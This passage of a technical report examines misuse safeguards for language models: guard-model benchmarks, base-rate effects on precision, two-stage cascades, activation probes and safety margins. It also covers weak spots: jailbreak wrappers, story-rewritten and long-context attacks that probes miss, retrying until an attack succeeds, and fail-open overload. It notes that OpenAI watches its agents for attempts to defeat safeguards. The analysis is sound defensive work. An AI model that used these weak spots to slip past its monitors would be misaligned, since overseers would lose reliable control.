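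In the earlier example with three bank questions, the question about what makes a bank flag a payment made up 60% of the harmful requests and 70% of the harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that starts blocking this question will stop 600 more harmful requests and nearly 700,000 more harmless ones out of every million requests.

A check's overall precision can hide how few of its least certain flags are correct. Suppose the check with 66% precision gets a lower threshold to catch another 2% of the harmful queries, and the newly flagged texts have a likelihood ratio of 10. It then makes 20 more correct flags and about 2,000 more false ones per million queries, and its overall precision drops to 28%.

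*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including on tests that put both harmful and harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers such as role-plays and encodings. The commercial detector Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of the harmful requests and 81.9% of the harmless ones, so it was only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated jailbreak detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. These rates show that the dedicated detectors were largely responding to the wrapper. They do not apply to ordinary traffic, because few honest users wrap their questions this way.

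Newer and larger general-purpose models did not usually catch more of these attacks, but most of them raised fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 76.6% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 25.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 77.7% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%. When attacks are rare, precision is roughly proportional to the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. That ratio rose from 3.0 to 5.4, so precision on such traffic would be about 80% higher with Sonnet 4.6 than with Sonnet 4.5.

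### How errors add up

Operators often run several checks and block a request if any of them flags it. With two checks, the combined false-positive rate is at least the larger of the two individual rates and at most their sum. It equals the sum if the two checks never flag the same harmless request.

Suppose a second check, also with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, catches half of the harmful queries that the first one misses. The detection rate rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the false-positive rate doubles to 0.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls from 66% to 49%. The second check adds 20 false blocks for each additional catch. That may well be acceptable, but the operator should compare it with how many false blocks per additional catch would result from lowering the first check's threshold.

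False flags also add up over the turns of a conversation, as they do over the tokens of a streamed reply. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn and 200 independent turns, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A long coding session with an agent can easily include that many turns, so a check that stops the session at any flag would wrongly interrupt nearly one in five such sessions. To wrongly interrupt at most 1% of them, the check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005% per turn.

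Errors also cluster across turns, so the real share of interrupted sessions would be lower, but the interruptions keep falling on the same people. A toxicologist, for example, will trigger a chemistry filter repeatedly.

Attackers benefit from similar arithmetic. If each attempt has a chance d of detection, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − dᵏ

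An attacker facing a check that detects 95% of attacks has a better than even chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts, and a 95% chance in 60. Ray derives the same formula for an agent that takes a series of harmful steps. In practice, sending the same prompt again may produce the same score, so the attacker has to vary it. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula suggests.

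However, repeated attempts produce repeated flags, and counting them is useful if the operator knows how they cluster. At a detection rate of 95%, an attacker fails 19 times on average before the first success. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only harmful requests. After one flag, the chance that the account is the attacker's is 1.9%. After two flags in two messages, it would be 97% if honest users' flags were independent. But if an honest user who has triggered one false flag has a 10% chance of triggering another, as someone working on a sensitive topic might, the chance after two flags is only about 15%.

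*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this problem for network security. Acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are a tiny share of users, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper analyzes waiting-time policies as a compromise. A chatbot operator can likewise block a single reply immediately but wait for further evidence before closing an account.

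### How open guard models score on requests and replies

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and on replies from four language models. Each text's label came from a majority vote of three other models. The table lists some of the resulting F1 scores next to the detection and false-positive rates that Waibl and colleagues measured on plain requests and replies. PolyGuard's figures in the last two columns are for the version built on Qwen.

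| Guard model | F1, requests (Wu and colleagues) | F1, replies | Requests: detected / false positives (Waibl and colleagues) | Replies: detected / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 66.0 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 62.9 | 70.4% / 2.0% | 82.3% / 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 83.6 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% |
| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 84.2 | 92.9% / 0.3% | 94.3% / 0.3% |

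All four models scored lower on replies than on requests in the first comparison, but the three that appear in the second detected more harmful replies than harmful requests. The test designs explain much of the disagreement. Waibl and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmful reply and every harmless request with a harmless one, so a guard could do well by judging only the request. Wu and colleagues collected replies that include many refusals of harmful requests, so a guard that reads both texts has to recognize that the reply is safe although the request is not. This is closer to real use, since most models refuse most plainly harmful requests.

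Some of the drop in F1 from prompts to replies comes from the smaller share of unsafe examples. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 57% of the prompts were unsafe, but only 45% of the replies were. For a guard with PolyGuard's error rates on requests, that change alone would lower F1 by about two points. The actual drop was seven points, so replies also seem to have been harder to judge. The reasoning that some models write before an answer was harder still. Llama Guard 4 scored only 50.7 on it.

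In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 81.1 on six sets of requests, compared with 68.5 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 averaged 65.0 on five sets of replies, consistent with the lower scores on replies in the table. Across all 13 test sets, including some that tested recognizing refusals, GuardReasoner led Llama Guard 3 by an average of 20.8 points. One request set came from HarmBench and contains only harmful prompts, so scores on it do not reflect false alarms.

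### Why F1 says little about deployment

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it inherits precision's dependence on the base rate. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items,

F1 = 2d / (1 + d + f)

This formula weights a percentage point of false positives about the same as a point of detection. In real traffic, where harmless requests may outnumber harmful ones by 1,000 to 1 or more, a point of false positives matters far more. Two hypothetical guards show the difference.

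| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 82% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.2% |
| F1 on a balanced test set | 90 | 90 |
| Precision at 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 29% |

Guard A produces about 111 false flags for each correct one, and guard B produces between two and three. An operator who compared only their F1 scores would see no reason to choose one over the other.

Published precision and F1 scores also fall sharply when harmful requests are rare. A hypothetical guard that detects 85% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 9% of harmless ones would have a respectable F1 of about 88 on a balanced test set. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a million requests would produce 850 correct flags and about 89,900 false ones, a precision of 0.94%. PolyGuard's 8-billion-parameter version, which had the highest F1 on requests in the study by Wu and colleagues, missed 9.58% of unsafe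 prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At the same base rate, its precision would fall from about 92% on the test set to just under 1%, and its F1 from 91 to about 2.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 guards on 79,331 prompts, of which 54.7% were unsafe. They ranked the guards by detection rate because they consider missed harm riskier than false alarms. Qwen3Guard 4B came first with 84.0%, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner came tenth with 51.1%, and Llama Guard 4 came twelfth with 33.3%. A program that flagged every prompt would top this ranking and have an F1 of 70.7, higher than eight of the 14 guards.

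The published precision and detection rates imply false-positive rates of about 46% for Qwen3Guard, 22% for GuardReasoner and 11% for Llama Guard 4. Harsh and colleagues' error breakdown would put Llama Guard 4 at 27%, but this is inconsistent with the precision they report for it. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be 0.2% for Qwen3Guard and 0.3% for Llama Guard 4, which reverses their order.

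Qwen3Guard can label a prompt safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues recommend blocking controversial prompts too. On their data, doing so raised the detection rate from 46.8% to 84.0% and F1 from 61.3 to 75.6, but it also raised the false-positive rate from about 7% to 46%. The extra flags covered 37% of the harmful prompts and 39% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio slightly below 1. The controversial label was therefore no evidence of harm on this data, even though using it raised F1. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were harmful, blocking controversial prompts would add about 1,050 false blocks for each additional harmful prompt caught.

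### False positives depend on the harmless examples

The false-positive rates in that study are high partly because of the harmless prompts it used. These all came from one collection of naturally occurring text, scored automatically for toxicity from 0 to 1, and Harsh and colleagues counted a text as safe if it scored 0.5 or less. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.3, the safe share of the whole benchmark fell from 45.3% to 9.4%. About four-fifths of the "safe" prompts therefore scored between 0.3 and 0.5, much closer to the borderline than everyday questions are.

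The same family of guards gives very different results on other harmless prompts. With controversial prompts counted as harmful, Qwen3Guard 8B flagged none of the 300 everyday prompts used by Waibl and colleagues. In the test by Chu and colleagues, it flagged 3.9% of the safe Taiwanese prompts, and 18 of its 21 false alarms concerned politics. One of those prompts asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were harmful and the guard caught all of them, a false-positive rate of 3.9% would mean that only 2.5% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

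Llama Guard 3 detected 56.4% of the unsafe Taiwanese prompts and flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. After Chu and colleagues trained it further on local examples, it detected 94.0% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 0.2% of the safe ones. The 0.2% comes from a single false alarm in 532 safe prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were unsafe, about 32% of the flagged prompts would be unsafe at the measured false-positive rate, but only 9% at the upper limit.

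Error rates also depend on subject matter. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest Llama Guard 3 model and the smallest ShieldGemma model each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and ShieldGemma 1.3%. The same ShieldGemma model detected only 18.3% of the harmful requests in the general set that Waibl and colleagues collected. A hospital and a general chatbot company could reasonably choose different guards.

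Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on their benchmark POLY-GUARD, which covers eight subject areas and is unrelated to the PolyGuard model. For each unsafe example, they generated a safe one on the same topic that complied with the rule. Llama Guard 4 detected 75.9% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples, with an F1 of 83.5, and 65.8% of the unsafe legal ones, with an F1 of 56.6. If safe and unsafe examples were equally common, these scores imply a precision of about 93% on cybersecurity and 50% on law, the latter no better than flagging at random. These precision figures are approximate because the scores are averages over several risk categories, but the difference is too large to be a rounding effect.

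### Measuring the rate that matters

Most test sets are too small to show that a false-positive rate is low enough for deployment. Waibl and colleagues note that zero false alarms in 300 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, Qwen3Guard's precision on requests could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 100%. As a rule of thumb, zero false alarms in n harmless examples gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that a check's rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless examples that resemble the operator's own traffic, with no false alarms.

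Operators have an advantage over the researchers because they already have that traffic. Almost all of it is harmless, so the share that a check flags is close to its false-positive rate, and operators can measure that rate without labeling any requests. If a new check flags 9% of an ordinary day's requests, nearly all of those flags are false. The detection rate is much harder to measure this way. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 requests would contain one harmful request on average, and someone would have to search the whole sample to find it.

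## Cheap first checks and costly second checks

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so an operator that runs an accurate but expensive classifier on every exchange spends almost all of its classifier budget on harmless ones. A cascade avoids most of this cost by running a cheap check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier, which decides whether to refuse them.

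### What a cascade costs and how much it can catch

Write c₁ for the cost of running the cheap check on one exchange, c₂ for the cost of the expensive check, and e for the share of traffic that the cheap check escalates. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e·c₂

The cascade stops an attack only if the cheap check escalates it and the expensive check then flags it. If the cheap check detects a share d₁ of attacks, and the expensive check flags a share s of the attacks it receives, then

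detection rate = d₁ · s ≤ d₁

Attacks that the first check misses never reach the second, so the second check can't catch them, however much it is improved. If each check caught 95% of attacks and their misses were independent, the two together would catch only about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

An operator can keep d₁ high by giving the first check a low threshold. This produces many false alarms, but a false alarm at this stage only sends the exchange to the second check for closer reading. Suppose 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, and the first check escalates 98% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. Out of a million exchanges, the second check receives 98 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones. If it flags 1% of those harmless exchanges, the cascade refuses 500 of them, or 0.05% of all traffic, instead of the 50,000 that the first check would have refused on its own.

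When attacks are this rare, the fraction of exchanges sent to the second check, e, is practically equal to the first check's false-positive rate, so most of the first check's mistakes just use extra compute. If the first check uses a tenth as much compute as the second, the cascade in this example uses 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, or 15% of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. Some honest users also wait a little longer while the second check processes their exchange.

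The first check doesn't have to recognize harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI safeguard whose first tier only checks whether an exchange concerns biology. Schwarz's probes might also be acceptable first stages, though they would be terrible filters on their own. They flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs, but also caught at least 94% of the harmful ones.

### Anthropic's cascade of two text classifiers

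Anthropic built its first cascade to reduce the cost of the exchange classifier. Both stages were exchange classifiers, and the cheap one was a model about a third of the size and cost of the expensive one. It escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of the expensive classifier as 1, the formula gives

cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cheap classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

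By this calculation, the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second-stage classifier on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage classifier and better serving software would have reduced compute by a factor of 3 without any cascade. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of 1.8. The published figures of one third and 10% are approximate, which may explain why the formula gives a somewhat larger saving.

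According to the formula, halving the escalated share would reduce the cost by only about 12%, whereas eliminating the cost of the cheap check would reduce it by 77%.

Adding the lightweight first classifier did not noticeably weaken the protection. Anthropic set that classifier's threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of attacks from earlier red teaming. Paid testers then found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of their attacks got answers to all the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

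However, according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A better-equipped attacker can therefore do more than the bounty results show.

### What an activation probe reads

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, each with its own activations. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

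z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations for one token, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant, and z is the probe's raw score. A higher z means a higher estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

The main model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

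Earlier research had suggested that such reductions in computation were possible. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, and that they worked as the first stage of a cascade. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes could match medium-sized language models at recognizing conversations that might lead to significant harm, using about a millionth of the computation.

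A probe and a text classifier can fail on different attacks because they use different evidence. A small text classifier may not be able to decode a cipher that the main model can, whereas a probe may be able to use the main model's decoding. But a linear probe can only add up evidence already in the main model's activations, while a text classifier can use all its layers to work out whether a chemistry question is dangerous.

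Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose attacks had not appeared in the training data. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much larger than the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with those of another text classifier, although all three had learned from similar data.

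Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked considerably better than using either alone. It also beat averaging the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same attacks they tested on, which favors the averages, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

### Anthropic's production system

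The system that Anthropic described in January 2026 puts a probe in front of a text classifier. The probe scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Suppose the system refuses an exchange when the combined score z is above 0. An attack with a probe score of +3 and a classifier score of −2 has a combined score of 0.75, so the system stops it even though the classifier alone would have let it through. A harmless chemistry question with scores of +2 and −5 has a combined score of −1.15 and passes. In an ordinary cascade, an attack has to get past only one of the checks, so checks with different weaknesses give an attacker two ways through. Combining the scores makes it harder for an escalated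 attack to get through by fooling only the classifier, but an attack that the probe does not escalate still gets through.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic without letting it refuse anyone. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one for every 110 escalations. That false-alarm rate would be intolerable if the probe could refuse people on its own.

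| | Two text classifiers | Probe, then text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic escalated | about 10% | 5.5% |
| Production traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Compute (separate input and output classifiers = 100) | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Testers' queries | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |

The compute figure is about what the formula predicts. Running the newer text classifier on everything would take about 50 on the table's compute scale, and 5.5% of that is 2.8. If the older system of separate classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as Anthropic's 2025 version did, the production system adds less than 1%.

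Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the most robust system they tested, because testers found only one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. That count is too small to support the ranking. If the two cascades in the table were equally vulnerable, chance alone would give the newer one such a low share of the six vulnerabilities about half the time. The results do show an eightfold reduction in compute with no sign of weaker protection. No attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, but this test used the same kind of bounty program as the earlier cascade's test, and experts outside that program found the earlier cascade's universal jailbreaks.

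### Requests buried in long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also from January 2026, describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input. The team trained them on short prompts because training on the activations of very long ones was 22 times as expensive. The team then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large codebases.

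Two established designs failed almost completely. One of them, a linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens, missed 99.1% of the attacks because averaging lets many low scores outweigh a few high ones. For example, if 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

An attention probe, which gives more weight to tokens it scores as important, missed 87.9%. Even if each request token counts 150 times as much as a code token, the request receives less than 2% of the total weight because there is so much more code.

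Taking the highest score instead of an average prevents this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has more tokens that might score high by accident. The team chose to average the scores within windows of ten tokens and use the highest average.

| How the check combines evidence | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
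| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The selected probe still had serious weaknesses. It missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as parts of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. It also missed 26% of attacks that became malicious over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%.

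These differences are a reason to use both, and Google DeepMind's cascade does so with two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Unlike a cascade in which the language model makes every decision to block, this one can block attacks that the language model would have missed. But it also blocks some harmless prompts without the language model checking them, and it still misses attacks that score below the lower threshold.

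A cascade that ran the probe first and sent about 8% of prompts on to Flash had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most comparisons, so the evidence for better accuracy is weak, but the saving is clear. One version of the cascade did at least as well as Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

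Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. The team acknowledges that the probes do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### Probes that learn phrasing instead of harm

A probe can fail on text unlike its training examples, such as long prompts. *False Sense of Security* (September 2025) reports an extreme case. Probes trained on pairs of public datasets, one harmful and one harmless, were more than 98% accurate on further examples from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

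A program that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, usually scoring above 95% accuracy. This suggested that the probes might also be relying on wording. To test this, the researchers had a language model replace only the dangerous part of each harmful prompt, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. Paraphrasing these prompts so that they no longer followed the originals' pattern raised that share to between 83% and 100%.

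The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Schwarz's probes flagged almost none of them.

The probes in *False Sense of Security* were simple. They read the activations for only a prompt's last token, mostly at the model's last layer, and each learned from a narrow set of examples. The results are a warning about how people train and test probes, but they do not show that a production probe trained on far more varied data has the same fault.

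A cascade makes a first-stage probe's false alarms much less serious, because the text classifier can correct them. For example, it can clear a question about stopping a computer program that the probe flagged for the word "kill". But if the probe misses a harmful request because its phrasing is unfamiliar, no later check corrects the mistake. Developers therefore need to test the probe mainly on kinds of attack that were absent from its training data.

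### Reflection AI's probe for agent sessions

Most of the probes described so far are first stages or experiments. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI published a probe that it tested as a standalone monitor. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built it for the company's Beam model to detect misuse during long sessions in which an agent writes and runs code.

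The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a small memory that it updates at every token, so each score can depend on much earlier events, but the computation per token does not grow with the length of the session. The researchers divided more than 52,000 training sessions into about a million chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk separately. Probes trained on these chunk labels were much better at locating the harm than otherwise identical probes trained on one label per session, but slightly worse at identifying which sessions contained any.

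The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that read each chunk along with the conversation before it. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds on separate data so that it flagged at most 5% or 1% of harmless sessions.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
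| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 1% setting | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% setting, the two monitors identified harmful sessions almost equally well. The probe was better at finding which chunks were harmful, but it also flagged more of the chunks labelled harmless. Many of those in harmful sessions looked harmful when the researchers read them.

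The probe had a clear advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labels from the same process that labeled the test sessions, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. A text classifier trained on the same million chunks might have done much better.

Locating the harm matters because an operator wants to stop an agent before it acts. The probe first flagged 56% of the harmful sessions during the first harmful chunk and another 10% earlier. It first flagged 28% later, possibly after the agent had done something harmful, and never flagged the remaining 6%.

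### False alarms and replayed attacks

At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users (0.56%). The three text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged between 0% and 0.09%, though they scored whole sessions rather than checking continuously. One false alarm in about 180 harmless sessions may be too many for a monitor that ends sessions, but would be very few for a first stage that only triggers a second check.

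The text monitors also did better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. The researchers tested all the monitors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but that measure includes false-positive rates far too high for real use. When only false-positive rates below 10% were counted, all three text monitors scored higher than the probe. At the stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones, while the text monitor GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about 3% of the requests flagged by the probe would be harmful, compared with 19% of those flagged by GLM, although GLM's false-positive rate is based on only two flagged harmless requests.

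Alfano and colleagues tested the probe against jailbreaks using recorded attacks from Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Of Shade's 15,507 attempts against Beam, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. They replayed these successful attacks with the probe running. The probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it, leaving 87 and reducing the success rate to 0.56%.

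Shade devised these attacks before the probe was in place, so it could not adapt them to the probe. Even among these recorded attacks, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors Shade was trying to produce. The 0.56% rate shows that the probe catches most attacks designed to beat Beam's other safeguards, but attackers who can adapt to the probe will probably succeed more often.

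This probe also did poorly on new kinds of data. A version trained only on synthetic sessions scored 0.698 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on sessions from real deployments and outside vendors. Replacing part of the synthetic data with sessions from those sources, without increasing the number of chunks, raised the score to 0.836.

### The delay a probe adds

A probe needs very little arithmetic, but the software still has to collect the activations, compute the scores and match each score to its token for many users at once. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics chips and held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the chips, the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% less text per second.

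Giving the probe a chip of its own reduced the loss to 0.6%. But the system then needed five chips to produce slightly less text than four had before, so each chip produced about 20% less. Sharing chips is cheaper overall in this setup, though a larger installation might be able to spread the cost of a dedicated chip over more users.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software that lets an operator run a probe inline, which delays the reply but can stop a request before the next token, or asynchronously, which avoids the delay.

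Khatri's software can also limit how long the model waits for an inline probe. If the probe takes too long, a fail-open system continues without a score, and a fail-closed system stops the request. Failing open keeps the service running during a fault but leaves it unprotected, which an attacker able to overload the probe could exploit. When the probe is only the first stage, the system can avoid this choice by treating a missing score as suspicious and escalating the exchange.

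### Cascades with more than two stages

A cascade can have further stages, each more expensive and each receiving only what the previous one passed on. If e₁ is the share of traffic that leaves the first stage and e₂ is the share of those cases that leaves the second, the cost of three stages is

cost = c₁ + e₁c₂ + e₁e₂c₃

The last stage can be a human reviewer. If the first stage escalates 5% of exchanges and the second passes on 1% of those, the reviewer receives 500 of every million exchanges.

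OpenAI monitors its own agents in this way during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers run on every token a model generates and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response, starting with the activation classifiers.

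OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, far more than Anthropic's production classifiers appear to use. If the later stages of a cascade have to investigate long sequences of actions, the cascade will use a lot of compute even when its probes use almost none.

A check can also save compute by reusing the main model's work without reading its activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation and its stored computations are still available, so the only extra compute is for the instruction and a brief answer, which includes a priority score for human review.

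At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues say it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it cannot block that reply. The 78% figure measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it leaves out misuse that both missed.

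## When the text cannot settle it: wider margins, fallback models and verified users

Penetration testers break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Many of their questions to a model are dual-use, so a better classifier or another stage in a cascade can't distinguish them from a criminal's. An operator can still block a wider range of requests, give a weaker answer, check who the user is, or review the account later.

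Anthropic has tried all of these with Claude Fable 5, released to the public on June 9, 2026. A small group of security organizations received the same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable's classifiers therefore have to block public access to abilities that the model has and some customers are allowed to use.

### A margin of harmless requests

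Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Widening the margin means lowering the threshold. This gives the operator no new information about the user, but it limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 20 points. A request for an attack tool that normally scores 75 would score 55, which gets past a threshold of 60 but not one of 30. The lower threshold would also block every harmless question that scores between 30 and 60. Anthropic similarly argues that a minor jailbreak unlocks requests inside the margin, nearly all of them harmless, without unlocking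 the dangerous ones.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. The table shows how it meant Fable 5's classifiers to treat each one in July 2026.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
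| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The classes depend on what kind of help the user requests, which the classifier can judge from the text, rather than on why the user wants it. Anthropic prohibits some activities that defenders regularly practice, such as evading security software, because these activities help attackers far more than defenders.

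The boundary between the two dual-use classes also moves over time. Finding a flaw is high-risk only if other widely available models cannot find it, so the same request can become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

Researchers at Amazon soon got past part of the margin. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls, and Fable 5 was offline until July 1. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company said the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work.

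Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, even though the technique gave attackers almost nothing new, according to Anthropic's own evidence. The new classifier also flags honest programmers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share of requests was probably much lower, because a session can contain many. If flags were independent, a rate of 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests if every session had 10 requests, or about 0.05% if every session had 100. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks fell across users. A biologist might see one in nearly every session, while a lawyer might never see one.

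Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, intervened about 60% less often per session than with the previous version. Some of the reduction came from a rule change that lets people use Fable to find vulnerabilities. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still trigger the safeguards.

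### Blocking almost all of biology

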